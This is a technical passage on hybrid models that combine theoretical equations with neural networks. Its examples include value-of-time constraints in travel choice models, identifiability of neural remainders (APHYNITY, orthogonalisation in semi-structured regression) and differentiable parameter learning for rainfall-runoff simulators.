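*Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018) reported the negative, zero and infinite values of time that led Han and colleagues to tighten their definition of an interpretable model. The researchers used 8,418 hypothetical choices by travellers in Singapore, who could walk, take public transport, hail a ride, drive or use a self-driving car. They searched for the settings that predicted best, which gave a network with five hidden layers, and then trained that network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights. On average, its accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than a logit's.

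The value of time in such a network is a ratio of two slopes:

value of time = (∂P/∂time) / (∂P/∂cost)

The ratio is infinite if P, the probability of choosing an option, does not change with cost, and zero if P does not change with time. It is negative if one of the slopes has the wrong sign. Across the 100 runs, the values of time were widely scattered and some were negative. In a single run, the median was a believable $27 an hour, but a sizeable share of travellers had negative values.

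Runs with similar accuracy also differed in how the probability of driving changed with the cost of driving. Three of them predicted 60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 percent of choices correctly. In the first, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 percent as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In the last, the probability began to rise once the cost passed $25, where the data were sparse. The elasticity of driving with respect to its own cost averaged −1.9 over the 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 5.0. Averaging the runs gave a smoother curve, but it still rose slightly at costs above $25.

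Modellers usually know without a survey that a higher price makes an option less attractive. They can impose this knowledge as a hard constraint by building it into the model's form, or as a soft constraint by adding a penalty for violations during training.

### Transforming the network's output

The usual hard constraint is a function that converts an unrestricted number a, computed by the network, into a number of the permitted kind.

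| Theoretical parameter | Formula | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Time or cost coefficient | β = −exp(a) | Below zero |
| Reaction rate | k = log(1 + exp(a)) (softplus) | Above zero |
| Coefficient that may be zero | β = −max(0, −a) (rectifier) | Zero or below |
| Quantity with known limits L and U | q = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−a)) (scaled sigmoid) | Between L and U |
| Shares of a whole | sₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) (softmax) | Positive, adding up to one |
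| Covariance matrix | Σ = C·Cᵀ (Cholesky factor C) | Positive definite |

The exponential and the softplus are nearly equal when the network's raw output, a, is very negative, but they differ greatly when a is large. At a = 5, the exponential gives 148 and the softplus gives 5.007. With an exponential, adding one to a multiplies the coefficient by about 2.7, so moderate differences in a between people become large differences in their coefficients. Han and colleagues tried the rectifier and the exponential in TasteNet-MNL, and chose the exponential for the Swissmetro survey because it predicted better. The exponential may have contributed to the long tail of high values of time that they found in that survey.

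Softmax suits shares of a total, such as the probabilities that a traveller belongs to each of several classes. Adding the same constant to every raw output aₖ leaves the shares unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between these outputs. This is harmless if the analyst interprets the shares rather than the raw outputs.

A covariance matrix describes how much several quantities vary and how they vary together. Its entries must be constrained jointly. For example, two tastes that each have a variance of 1 cannot have a covariance of 1.5, because the variance of their difference would be 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The network can guarantee a valid covariance matrix by computing a Cholesky factor, which is a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal, and multiplying it by its transpose. For two tastes, the network computes three numbers and exponentiates the two on the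 diagonal to make them positive. If the factor has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), the variances are 4 and 10 and the covariance is 2.

### Curves that can only rise or only fall

When utility is linear in cost, restricting the sign of the cost coefficient is enough to fix the direction of the effect. When a network represents a whole curve, as in the differential equations of Loman and Baker, the theory may require the curve to only rise or only fall. They guarantee a rising curve by using only increasing activation functions and replacing each weight w with softplus(v), where v is unrestricted. The network's slope is then a sum of products of positive numbers, so it is positive. For a falling curve, they make every weight negative and use an odd number of layers, so each product has an odd number of negative factors and the slope is negative.

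This restriction can rule out more curves than the modeller intended. A network with positive weights and only softplus activations is always convex. Its slope never decreases as the input grows, so it cannot represent a production rate that saturates. Loman and Baker found that fitted curves tended to take on the shape of the activation function, and they mixed softplus and sigmoid activations to prevent this.

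Lattice networks are another way to guarantee monotone curves. A lattice is a table of learned values at the points of a grid, with interpolation between them. The curve never falls if each value is at least as high as the one before it. Choice modellers have used lattices for this purpose, as Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, which has the same main title as the earlier Singapore study.

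### Penalties during training

Feng and colleagues themselves mainly study soft constraints. For each surveyed trip, they calculate how the probability of choosing an option changes with that option's own cost and time, and penalise any slope that is positive. Training minimises

−log-likelihood + λ · Σ max(0, ∂P(i)/∂xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the cost or time of option i, the sum runs over trips, options and attributes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary network can then remain flexible, with no utility formula written by an expert.

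They tested this on travel surveys from Chicago and London, averaging each result over ten training runs. In one test, they split 10,000 Chicago trips at random into training and test sets. In another, they trained models on the cheaper London trips and tested the models on the most expensive fifth, as a planner might do to forecast the effect of an unusually high charge. They counted how often a higher cost clearly lowered an option's predicted probability, and how often it clearly raised it.

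| Model | Chicago, random split: falls | Chicago: rises | London, expensive trips: falls | London: rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.8% | 7.8% | 18.5% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary network with slope penalty | 99.0% | 0.1% | 96.8% | 2.3% |
| TasteNet-MNL, no constraint | 99.8% | 0.1% | 31.3% | 65.7% |
| TasteNet-MNL, rectifier | 42.6% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |
| TasteNet-MNL, exponential | 99.9% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |

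The penalty worked well even on expensive trips, but it did not remove every violation. Han and colleagues had chosen hard constraints because a penalty cannot enforce a restriction on unseen data. Training checks the slopes only at particular inputs, and the network may behave differently elsewhere. The exponential, by contrast, keeps the cost coefficient negative for any traveller and any fare.

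Penalties helped most when data were scarce. With 1,000 Chicago trips, they raised the share of correct cost responses from 66.4 to 98.5 percent and improved the network's predictions for new trips. With 10,000 trips, a strong penalty made predictions worse. Hard constraints can also reduce accuracy. When Feng and colleagues tested TasteNet-MNL on the most expensive Chicago trips, it responded to cost in the right direction without a constraint, and adding the exponential constraint lowered its log-likelihood from −1,486 to −1,995.

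A penalty also has to match what the modeller knows. Economic theory gives reason to expect demand to fall as price rises, but no general reason to expect a gentle fall. When Feng and colleagues tried the common practice of penalising large slopes in either direction, the curves flattened, and one version reduced the share of correct cost responses in Chicago from 88.8 to 70.6 percent.

Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, apply their penalty to invented travellers. They generate pairs who are identical except that one faces a slightly higher cost or travel time, and penalise the network when the choice probability moves in the wrong direction. The penalty doesn't require observed choices, so the pairs can include fares far above any in the survey. This extends the restriction to more of the inputs that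 a forecast might need, but doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies it.

On the Swissmetro survey, the penalty reduced the share of negative values of car time from 28.0 percent to zero, while accuracy on the test data fell from 70.1 to 69.1 percent. Haj Yahia and colleagues also penalised a network that computes each option's utility from that option's own attributes. The share of negative values fell from 5.4 to 0.6 percent, but the average value of car time became 2,747 francs an hour. The median was 107 francs, so a few travellers with very large values had raised the average. The penalty restricted the signs of the time and cost slopes but still allowed cost slopes close to zero.

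### The right sign with the wrong value

The rectifier in TasteNet-MNL never gave cost a positive effect, but in Chicago the probability clearly fell with cost in only 42.6 percent of cases. In most of the others, cost had almost no effect. Feng and colleagues do not explain the result, but a well-known weakness of rectifiers would produce it. When a is positive, the coefficient is zero and small changes in a leave it there, so the gradient is also zero and that traveller's choices cannot correct the coefficient. If this happens for every traveller in the training data, cost permanently drops out of the model. The result varied greatly between training runs, which fits this explanation because only some starting weights would lead to a zero gradient. The rectifier did not cause this problem in the simulation by Han and colleagues.

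A scaled sigmoid has a related problem at its limits. Suppose an analyst restricts the value of time to between $5 and $50 an hour, but one group's true value is $60. Training keeps increasing the sigmoid's input, a, so the estimate approaches $50 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. The estimate then reflects the analyst's limit but can be mistaken for a finding about the group. Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable there because they assume the estimate could have fallen on either side. A cluster of estimates near a limit suggests this problem, and refitting with a wider range shows whether they move. Salvadé and Hillel saw a similar cluster at zero when they required coefficients to have the expected sign.

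A forced sign can also conceal a mistake in the equation. Suppose each extra franc of fare lowers a train's utility by 0.05, but more expensive trains are more comfortable, and the added comfort per franc raises utility by 0.08. An analyst who leaves comfort out of the equation would find a cost coefficient of about +0.03. In an ordinary logit, as Feng and colleagues point out, the analyst can easily spot the wrong sign and revise the equation or check the data. With an exponential output, the coefficient would be just below zero, say −0.001. If the time coefficient is −0.02 per minute, the value of time would then be 1,200 francs an hour, instead of the 24 given by the correct cost coefficient.

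The analyst can fit the model without the constraint first, to see whether the estimates violate it and so warn of a problem. Feng and colleagues see an advantage here for soft constraints, because how strong the penalty can be before the model fits the data noticeably worse gives some indication of whether the assumption agrees with people's behaviour.

Values that satisfy a constraint can still differ widely. In the Swissmetro study by Haj Yahia and colleagues, the median value of time on the train was 25 francs an hour in the ordinary network with a penalty, 63 in the network with separate utilities and a penalty, and 101 in a logit model. Nearly all the individual values behind these medians were positive, so a sign constraint could not help a planner choose among the three estimates.

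### Fixing the scale once

A logit model needs only one scale normalisation. Analysts usually fix the standard deviation of the random part of utility at π/√6, or about 1.28. They can instead fix the cost coefficient at −1 and estimate the standard deviation, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Han and colleagues fixed the cost coefficient at −1 for everyone and kept the standard logit formula. This was harmless in their simulation, because they had generated the choices in the same way. For the real travellers in the Swissmetro survey, it adds the assumption that the random part of everybody's utility has a standard deviation of 1.28 units of cost. This assumption depends on the unit, since 1.28 units means $1.28 if the analyst enters costs in dollars and $128 if in hundreds of dollars. In an ordinary logit, changing the unit would only rescale the coefficient.

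Suppose two groups of travellers both value time at $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. The random part of utility has a standard deviation of $1.28 in the steady group and twice that in the noisy group, perhaps because its members read the survey less carefully. Each traveller can pay extra for an option that saves ten minutes, worth $5 to them. The last column gives the value of time an analyst would infer for the noisy group with both the cost coefficient and the standard deviation fixed.

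| Extra cost | Steady group choosing the faster option | Noisy group choosing it | Inferred value of time, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 88% | 73% | $24 an hour |
| $7 | 12% | 27% | $36 an hour |

In the first row, the logarithm of the noisy group's odds is 1. The fixed model sets this equal to 10v − 3, where v is the value of a minute, which gives v = 0.40. In the second row, the logarithm is −1 and the model sets it equal to 10v − 7, which gives v = 0.60. The noisy group therefore appears to value time less than the steady group when the faster option is a good deal, and more when it is a bad one. If the survey contained both trips equally often, the errors would cancel and the estimate would be $30 an hour, but the model would still predict the noisy group's choices badly.

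With a coefficient function, this error can look like a real effect. For example, if older people answer surveys more noisily, and the network receives age but can change only the time coefficient, the estimated value of time may vary with age even if the true value does not.

An analyst who has data on both trips can avoid the error by estimating a cost coefficient for each group. For the noisy group, the two rows then give a cost coefficient of −0.5 and a time coefficient of −0.25, whose ratio is the correct 50 cents a minute. In a hybrid model, the network can supply two outputs instead of one:

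V = μ(z) · (−cost − v(z) · time)

Here z is the traveller's characteristics, v is the value of time and μ is a positive scale that is smaller for people who choose more noisily. The analyst can restrict v directly to a sensible range, which avoids dividing by a cost coefficient near zero. But μ has no simple psychological meaning, because a person who cares little about time or money makes the same choices as a person who cares more but chooses noisily.

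### A pathway with one observed species

Constraints can also help to determine a parameter elsewhere in the model. Loman and Baker simulated a chain of four chemical species in which each one represses the production of the next:

dX₁/dt = −d·X₁

dX₂/dt = R(X₁) − d·X₂

dX₃/dt = R(X₂) − d·X₃

dX₄/dt = R(X₃) − d·X₄

The same repression function R appears three times. Its true form is a Hill function that falls from 1.05 to 0.05 as the repressor concentration increases, most steeply near 0.4. The true decay rate d is 1. Loman and Baker generated 50 measurements of X₄ alone, with 15 percent noise, so the first three species had to be inferred from their effect on X₄.

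They fitted four versions of R and estimated d each time. To check how well the data determined d, they fixed d at a series of values, refitted everything else and recorded how quickly the fit worsened. To check the same for R, they repeated the fitting from many random starting points and measured the average distance between the resulting curves.

| Version of R | Prediction of the unobserved species | How well the data determined d | Average distance between fitted curves |
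|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing network with the true bounds | Accurate | Best | 0.744 |
| Hill function with unknown parameters | Accurate | Second | 10.4 |
| Decreasing network without upper and lower bounds | Intermediate | Third | 7.41 |
| Network required only to be non-negative | Large errors | Worst | 3.66 × 10¹³ |

With both constraints, the data determined d almost as well as when Loman and Baker supplied the exact function R. The order for R differs slightly from the order for d because the decreasing network gave somewhat more consistent curves than the Hill function. The distance in the last row is so large because some of the unconstrained curves reached extremely high production rates while still fitting the measurements of X₄.

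Loman and Baker gave the best version the true bounds of 0.05 and 1.05, which few experimenters would know. They did not bound the Hill function, although they note that an analyst could impose similar bounds on it. The experiment therefore shows how much two accurate facts about a curve can contribute when the measurements are indirect, but not that a constrained network is better than a correct formula. Bounds that were precise but wrong would restrict the curves just as tightly, and could make a wrong decay rate look well determined.

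New simulated measurements from the same pathway gave similar results, but the benefit for the decay rate disappeared when Loman and Baker repeated the comparison with the Goodwin oscillator, a model of a gene whose product eventually represses it. All four versions determined the decay rate about equally well, but much less well than when R was known. The decreasing network with bounds again recovered R. Without bounds, it gave similar curves from one fit to the next, but they were wrong at low repressor concentrations.

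## Adding a neural remainder to a theoretical term

Suppose an engineer measures the force y needed to stretch or compress a spring by a distance x. The textbook law is y = θ·x, where θ is the spring's stiffness. This spring gets stiffer as it deforms, and its true force is y = 2x + x³. A straight line fits badly, so the engineer keeps the law and adds a neural remainder, a network g that learns what the law misses:

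y = f(x; θ) + g(x), with f(x; θ) = θ·x

The sum can fit the measurements perfectly, but θ could be almost anything. If θ is 2, the network has to learn x³. If θ is 1, it has to learn x + x³, and if θ is −5, it has to learn 7x + x³. All these versions predict the same force for every x, so further measurements cannot help the engineer choose between them. In general, for any other value θ′,

f(x; θ) + g(x) = f(x; θ′) + [g(x) + f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)]

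and a flexible network can represent the function in square brackets. A sign constraint doesn't solve the problem, because requiring a positive stiffness rules out −5 but leaves 1 and 40.

This is the loss of identifiability that Takeishi warns about, and the fitted value depends on details such as the starting weights. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, added a network to a linear formula and simulated data with true coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5. In most settings, the typical error in the fitted coefficients exceeded 1.5, the average size of the true coefficients. Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, found an extreme case in real data when they predicted the turning forces at people's joints from motion-sensor signals. The network absorbed almost all of the linear relationship,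 so the part of the model meant for interpretation showed no effect of the shank sensor, although a later correction to the model revealed clear effects.

The modeller therefore needs an extra rule to settle the split, and the choice of rule determines what θ means.

### Giving the two terms different variables

Learning-MNL, the model of Sifringer and colleagues, uses variables such as time and cost only in the expert's formula and all other variables only in the network. Because travel time does not enter the network, one extra minute changes the utility by exactly the time coefficient, as in TasteNet-MNL.

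Sifringer and colleagues tested this on simulated choices between two options, with the true utility −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + q·c. They assumed the analyst knows that p, a and b belong in the formula but has not thought of multiplying q by c. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time with 1,000 simulated people for training and 200 for testing.

| Model | Variables the network receives | Average error, coefficient of p | Average error, coefficient of a | Correct test predictions |
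|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | No network | 6.4% | 14.4% | 77% |
| Logit without the product q·c | No network | 26.7% | 26.7% | 66% |
| Learning-MNL | q and c | 7.1% | 15.2% | 76% |
| Linear formula plus network, same variables in both | All five | 60% | 74% | 75% |

The last model predicts nine percentage points better than the incomplete logit, but its coefficients are more than twice as far from the true values. Learning-MNL predicts about as well as that model and recovers the coefficients nearly as accurately as a logit with the true formula.

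A coefficient in Learning-MNL describes a variable's effect among people with the same values for the network's inputs, so it can be estimated only if the variable differs among those people. If a railway sets every fare at 20 cents a kilometre and the network receives the distance, the network can compute the fare, and the original ambiguity returns. Sifringer and colleagues studied milder cases by making q increasingly correlated with p. Their model was practically as accurate as the true formula up to a correlation of 0.4, and still better than the incomplete logits up to 0.8. Even when the data identify the coefficient, errors in what the network has learned can bias it, a problem that double machine learning addresses.

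Han and colleagues object that the separation rules out interactions between the two sets of variables. If only the network receives income, then income can change how inclined people are to take the train, but not how much they mind a longer journey, which it can change in TasteNet-MNL.

When the true coefficient varies, a model with a single coefficient estimates a weighted average. In an ordinary regression, the weights depend on how much the variable varies within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size have travel-time coefficients of −0.4 and −0.8, and the network takes group membership as an input. If the variance of travel time is three times as large in the second group, the estimate is −0.7, although the average over people is −0.6. A survey of the same people on different journeys could give a different estimate.

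Han and colleagues also call the assignment of variables to the two parts arbitrary. On the Swissmetro survey, Sifringer and colleagues tried two assignments. Their table of values of time divides the cost coefficient by the time coefficient, the reverse of the usual definition, and so shows the value rising as the models improve. The usual ratio, calculated from their printed coefficients, falls:

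| Model | Value of time, francs an hour |
|---|---|
| Logit with the original formula | 116 |
| Logit with all the variables | 75 |
| Learning-MNL, original formula plus network | 68 |
| Learning-MNL, only time, cost and frequency outside the network | 64 |

Moving age, luggage, the season ticket and the type of seat into the network changed the value by only 4 francs. The largest change came from adding the omitted variables to an ordinary logit without a network. With all the variables available, the network lowered the value by a further 11 francs. The ratio was stable for networks with between 10 and 200 hidden units, and larger networks overfitted.

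ResLogit, which Wong and Farooq (2019), in *ResLogit*, propose as a variant, does not separate the inputs. Its network receives the theoretical utilities of all the options and adjusts each one. With a single layer, the remainder for option i is

gᵢ = −ln(1 + exp(Σⱼ cᵢⱼ Vⱼ))

where the weights cᵢⱼ describe how the options affect one another. This can reduce the logit's error with near-identical options, like the bus and the railway in Small's example. For a car and two identical buses, Wong and Farooq set the weights by hand and raised the car's predicted share from one third to 0.48.

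However, the remainder now changes whenever travel time changes. One extra minute on option i alters its adjusted utility by β·(1 − cᵢᵢ·s), where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all the utilities. It can alter the other options' utilities too, so β is only part of the effect of a minute. On 60,365 trips that people in Montreal recorded with their phones, a 16-layer ResLogit raised validation accuracy from 72.0 to 76.7 percent. The coefficient of trip time for walking was 0.863 in the logit and −0.752 in the ResLogit. Wong and Farooq regard the model as about as interpretable as a logit, but an analyst cannot compare these two coefficients directly, because the second omits the effect that passes through the network.

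### Making the remainder as small as possible

In the spring example, both terms need the same variable, so the engineer cannot separate the inputs. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, choose the split in which the network contributes least. Their framework, APHYNITY, applies to systems that change over time. If X is the state of the system, such as the angle and velocity of a pendulum, the model is dX/dt = Fₚ(X) + Fₐ(X), where Fₚ is the physical theory and Fₐ the network. The objective is to

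minimise ‖Fₐ‖ subject to dX/dt = Fₚ(X) + Fₐ(X) on every observed trajectory

The norm ‖Fₐ‖ measures the size of the network's contribution. In the experiments, its square is the sum of the network's squared outputs over the observed states. Because training cannot satisfy the condition exactly, Yin and colleagues minimise ‖Fₐ‖ + λ · (prediction error) and increase λ during training in proportion to the remaining error.

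For the spring, the rule has an exact solution. If the theory's slope is θ, the network has to supply (2 − θ)x + x³. When x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, so the average squared remainder is

(2 − θ)²/3 + 2(2 − θ)/5 + 1/7

The remainder's average square is smallest when 2 − θ = −3/5, so θ = 2.6 and the remainder is x³ − 0.6x. Its average square is then 0.023, compared with 0.143 when θ = 2. The larger slope leaves less for the network to fit because a straight line can approximate much of x³ over this range.

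The parameter is now well defined, but it is the slope that the engineer would get by fitting a straight line to the data without any network. It isn't the stiffness for small movements, which is 2. It also depends on the range of the measurements. If x ran from −2 to 2, the same spring would have a fitted slope of 4.4. Other rules give other answers:

| Rule for the remainder | θ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
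| Smallest average square, x from −1 to 1 | 2.6 | x³ − 0.6x |
| Smallest maximum size, x from −1 to 1 | 2.75 | x³ − 0.75x |
| No slope at x = 0 | 2 | x³ |

An engineer who defines stiffness as the response to very small movements should use the last rule. All three splits predict the same forces, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

Yin and colleagues prove that their rule yields a smallest remainder if at least one of the functions that the theory can produce is nearest to the true function, a property called proximinality. The split is unique if there is always exactly one nearest function, which makes the set of functions a Chebyshev set. With the squared norm, any closed convex set qualifies, including the set of all straight lines through zero. A theory that allowed only y = x and y = −x would not, because both lines are equally far from y = x² on a range symmetric about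 zero. A unique split doesn't guarantee unique parameters. If a theory contained the term a·b·x, the rule would determine the product a·b but not a and b separately.

Yin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with friction, then fitted models whose equation either left friction out or included it. The first column of the table shows the error in the period, and the second shows the average error across both physical parameters, the period and the damping coefficient.

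| Model | Equation without friction | Complete equation |
|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 13.2% | 0.45% |
| Equation plus unrestricted network | 4.5% | 4.65% |
| APHYNITY | 4.0% | 0.39% |

When the equation lacked friction, most of the improvement came from adding a network at all, and keeping the network's contribution small helped only slightly. Keeping it small mattered much more when the equation was complete, because an unrestricted network then fitted some of what the equation already described and made the parameter error ten times larger, which APHYNITY prevented. The squared norm of the remainder was 132 without friction in the equation and 8.5 with it, so its size also indicated how much the theory was missing.

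APHYNITY and the equation alone give different estimates of the pendulum's period, although the two methods agree in the spring example. Yin and colleagues fitted the equation alone to whole trajectories in which the swings died away. The equation leaves out friction, so the fit adjusted the period to make up for it. APHYNITY instead makes the neural remainder as small as possible, which gives the best fit of the theory to the rates of change at each moment.

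That fit can still be wrong. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues consider a pendulum whose acceleration is −2φ − 2v, where φ is the angle and v the velocity, together with a theory that allows only −a·φ. They conclude that the smallest remainder gives the correct value, a = 2. Minimising the average square actually gives

a = 2 + 2 · average(φ·v) / average(φ²)

which equals 2 only if angle and velocity are uncorrelated. When a swing dies away, the average of φ·v is negative. For their example trajectory, φ = e⁻ᵗ cos t, followed until the pendulum stops, the formula gives a = −2/3. No pendulum has a negative value of a, and if the theory requires a positive one, the estimate moves towards zero. Friction was much weaker in their experiments, but the same correlation may explain part of the remaining 4 percent error.

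Engineers can sometimes check the learned remainder against a separate measurement. In *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, De Groote, Kikken and colleagues (2019) modelled a motor that drives a slider back and forth against a spring. They used a network to represent the unknown load force and fitted it jointly with the machine's physical parameters, using only the motor's torque and measured motion. They report that the learned force accurately matched a separate measurement of the spring's force. A remainder has a clearer meaning when it has a specific place in the equation, a unit and a separate measurement than when it collects every error of the theory.

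Takeishi points out that penalising the size of the network's output suits additive models but has no obvious equivalent when a network transforms the theory's output. For such cases, Takeishi proposes flatness-seeking training. Additive models can also give the theory and network terms explicit weights, as theory-based residual networks do.

### Removing what the theory could have explained

Statisticians developed a different rule for semi-structured networks, which add a neural network to a regression formula. The regression might use a patient's age and weight, while the network takes both of those variables and a medical image. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) removes from the network everything that the regression could represent.

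Let X be a table with one row for each observation and one column for each term in the theory, and let u be the list of the network's outputs for the same observations. Regressing u on X gives the fitted values P·u, where

P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix P projects any list of numbers onto the space spanned by the theoretical terms. The model keeps only what is left of the network's output:

prediction = Xβ + (I − P)u

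where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The network's contribution is now orthogonal to every column of X, so no part of it can move into the theoretical term. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* applies the projection to the last hidden layer during training, before the final weighted sum.

The projection can also be done after training. Rügamer fits the model without restrictions, regresses the network's output on X, adds the resulting coefficients to β and subtracts the fitted values from the network. This leaves the predictions for the data unchanged. Suppose training on the spring data stopped at θ = −5 with the network at 7x + x³. Regressing the network's output on x gives a slope of 7 + 0.6 = 7.6, so the corrected θ is −5 + 7.6 = 2.6. If training had stopped at θ = 1 with the network at x + x³, the slope would be 1.6 and the corrected θ would again be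 2.6.

Orthogonalisation therefore agrees with the smallest-remainder rule here. The two always agree when the theory is linear in its parameters and the norm is the average square over the same data, because removing the projection makes the remainder as small as possible. The smallest-remainder rule also covers theories that are not linear in their parameters, such as an exponential decay with an unknown rate, which have no fixed set of columns to project onto. Orthogonalisation has the advantage of being a direct calculation, with no penalty to adjust.

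With a squared-error loss, the corrected β is the same as in an ordinary regression without the network, so the network improves only the predictions. Once training has found the best β for its network, the model's errors are uncorrelated with every column of X, so regressing the predictions on X gives the same coefficients as regressing the observed outcomes on X. In a logit, the projection acts on the log-odds instead of the observed outcomes, so the corrected β can differ from the estimate without the network.

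Orthogonalisation and separate inputs can give different coefficients for the same variable. Suppose that blood pressure rises by 0.4 units per year of age among people whose blood vessels look alike. Vessel damage visible in an image also raises blood pressure, and because it accumulates with age, it adds another 0.3 units per year on average. A model that gives age to the formula and only the image to the network estimates a coefficient of 0.4, provided the image does not completely reveal the patient's age. After orthogonalisation the coefficient is 0.7, because the projection also assigns to age the 0.3 units that come from vessel damage. The 0.7 describes how blood pressure differs between older and younger patients, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as the effect of age apart from vessel damage.

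### The cost of projection and its extensions

The matrix P has a row and a column for every observation, so it would have more than 10¹⁶ entries for the about 120 million US flight records that Rügamer analysed. Training usually handles data in small batches, so earlier software projected within each batch. If a batch has fewer observations than the theory has terms, the projection removes the network's entire contribution. The prediction for one flight also depends on which others are in its batch, an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size. Modellers can avoid this error by switching off the projection when they make predictions, but the difficulties in training remain.

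On the Airfoil benchmark, projecting during training gave a mean squared error of 113 to 115, hardly better than the 119 of a model with no network. Correcting the model after training gave errors of 6 to 14. Rügamer also showed how to make the exact correction without forming P. The program goes through the data in batches, adds up XᵀX and Xᵀu, and then solves one small system of equations. For n observations and p theoretical terms, it stores about p² + n numbers. In the flight data, the correction changed most of the estimated effects only slightly, but the estimated effects of the scheduled departure and arrival times on delays became larger.

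Rügamer and colleagues extended the correction to models whose inputs and outputs are whole curves, such as the motion of a leg over a stride. *findr* (2026) uses orthogonalisation in a credit risk model whose regression formula and network receive the same information about a borrower. It computes the projection from a thin QR decomposition, which replaces X with a table of the same size with perpendicular columns of length one. *LiD-GLM* (2026) applies the regression to a network that adjusts the inputs of a linear formula, and moves the linear part of the adjustment into the formula's coefficients.

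None of these versions works properly when the theory has more terms than there are observations, because the theoretical part can then represent any list of outputs, leaving nothing for the network. Rügamer found a related problem with smooth curves, which modellers often penalise for bending too much. An ordinary projection ignores this penalty, so it removes more from the network's output than the penalised curve should represent. Including the same penalty in the projection corrects this.

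The projection removes only what the theoretical columns can represent. As *deepregression* (2021) explains, if the formula is linear, the network can no longer learn the linear effect of a single variable, but it can still learn interactions of any order. It can also learn curves, such as the x³ − 0.6x that remains for the spring. If the engineer replaced the straight line with a flexible curve in x, the theoretical part would fit the whole force and the remainder would be zero.

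If the network also receives a variable, that variable's coefficient in an orthogonalised model is therefore not the effect of changing it. At x = 0.9, for example, the spring's force increases by about 4.4 units per unit of stretch, while θ is 2.6. Likewise, with a model like *findr*, a lender cannot tell from the income coefficient alone how a higher income would affect one borrower's risk, because the network's output may change as well. The lender has to change the income in both parts of the model and compare the predictions before and after.

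## Networks that feed a simulator or a measurement model

In a choice model, the network's output passes through one multiplication and a softmax before it is compared with the data. Other hybrid models have many more steps in between. In hydrology, a network may supply a drainage rate to a simulator, which then simulates fifteen years of water movement in a river basin, and only the simulated river flow is compared with measurements. As with values of time, there are no known correct drainage rates to train the network on, so the output can be read as a drainage rate because the simulator uses it as one.

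### A river basin as a leaking store

Rainfall-runoff models represent a basin as one or more stores of water. The simplest version has a single store and updates it once a day:

Q(t) = k · S(t)

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − E(t) − Q(t)

Here S is the stored water, P the day's rain, Q the streamflow and E the evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates or leaves through plants. All are in millimetres over the basin. The parameter k is the fraction of the stored water that drains each day. The second equation conserves water, so all the rain has to stay in the store or leave as evapotranspiration or streamflow.

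Suppose the store holds 100 mm and there is no rain or evaporation for two weeks. If k is 0.1, the river carries 10 mm on the first day, then 9 and 8.1. If k is 0.2, it carries 20, 16 and 12.8. After t days the flow is 100·k·(1 − k)ᵗ, and training would use the derivative of this flow with respect to k to correct k. At k = 0.1, the derivative is 100 at the start, zero after nine days and about −13 after fourteen, because draining the store faster increases the flow at first and reduces it later. If the real river runs higher than the model at first and lower two weeks later, both errors push k upwards.

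The chain rule carries the correction on to each weight w of the network that supplied k:

∂loss/∂w = Σₜ ∂loss/∂Q(t) · ∂Q(t)/∂k · ∂k/∂w

The middle factor comes from the simulator, so the program has to be able to differentiate the simulator as well as the network.

### One network for many basins

Hydrologists have traditionally calibrated such models one place at a time, with search algorithms that run the simulator thousands of times. Because each place has little data, very different parameter values often fit the observations equally well, a problem called equifinality. Neighbouring places with similar land can then get very different parameters.

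Tsai, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *From calibration to parameter learning*, replaced the separate searches with a single network:

θ = g(A, x)

Here θ denotes the simulator's parameters, A the fixed attributes of a place, such as its soil and slope, and x its weather. This method, called differentiable parameter learning, is a coefficient function with a simulator in place of the utility formula. The network is trained on all the places with a single loss, so it can give a basin an unusual drainage rate only if the basin's inputs are unusual.

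They used two simulators, HBV and VIC. They rewrote HBV, a simple Swedish model with stores for snow, soil water and groundwater, in a machine-learning library that differentiates it automatically. For the more complex VIC, they trained another network to imitate the simulator and differentiated that network instead. The network's soil moisture had a median correlation of 0.91 with VIC's, so a parameter learned this way takes its meaning from a close copy of VIC.

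In the main test, Tsai and colleagues fitted VIC to satellite measurements of soil moisture across the United States. With enough training sites, the network and a standard evolutionary search fitted the measurements about equally well but gave different parameters. One parameter controls how much rain runs off instead of soaking into the ground. The network's map of it varied smoothly, followed the country's wet and dry regions, and showed an area of poorly drained soils that also appears in soil surveys. The search algorithm's map looked random. The smoothness is weak evidence that the network's parameters are right, because neighbouring places have similar soils and weather, and a single network will usually give them similar parameters either way.

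Evapotranspiration was a better test because neither method had fitted it, and it separated the two sets of parameters where the soil moisture data could not. Tsai and colleagues compared the simulated evapotranspiration with estimates from a different satellite mission. The correlation across the country was 0.75 for the network and 0.69 for the search. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean, was 0.55 for the network, 0.38 for the search and 0.44 for VIC's standard parameters.

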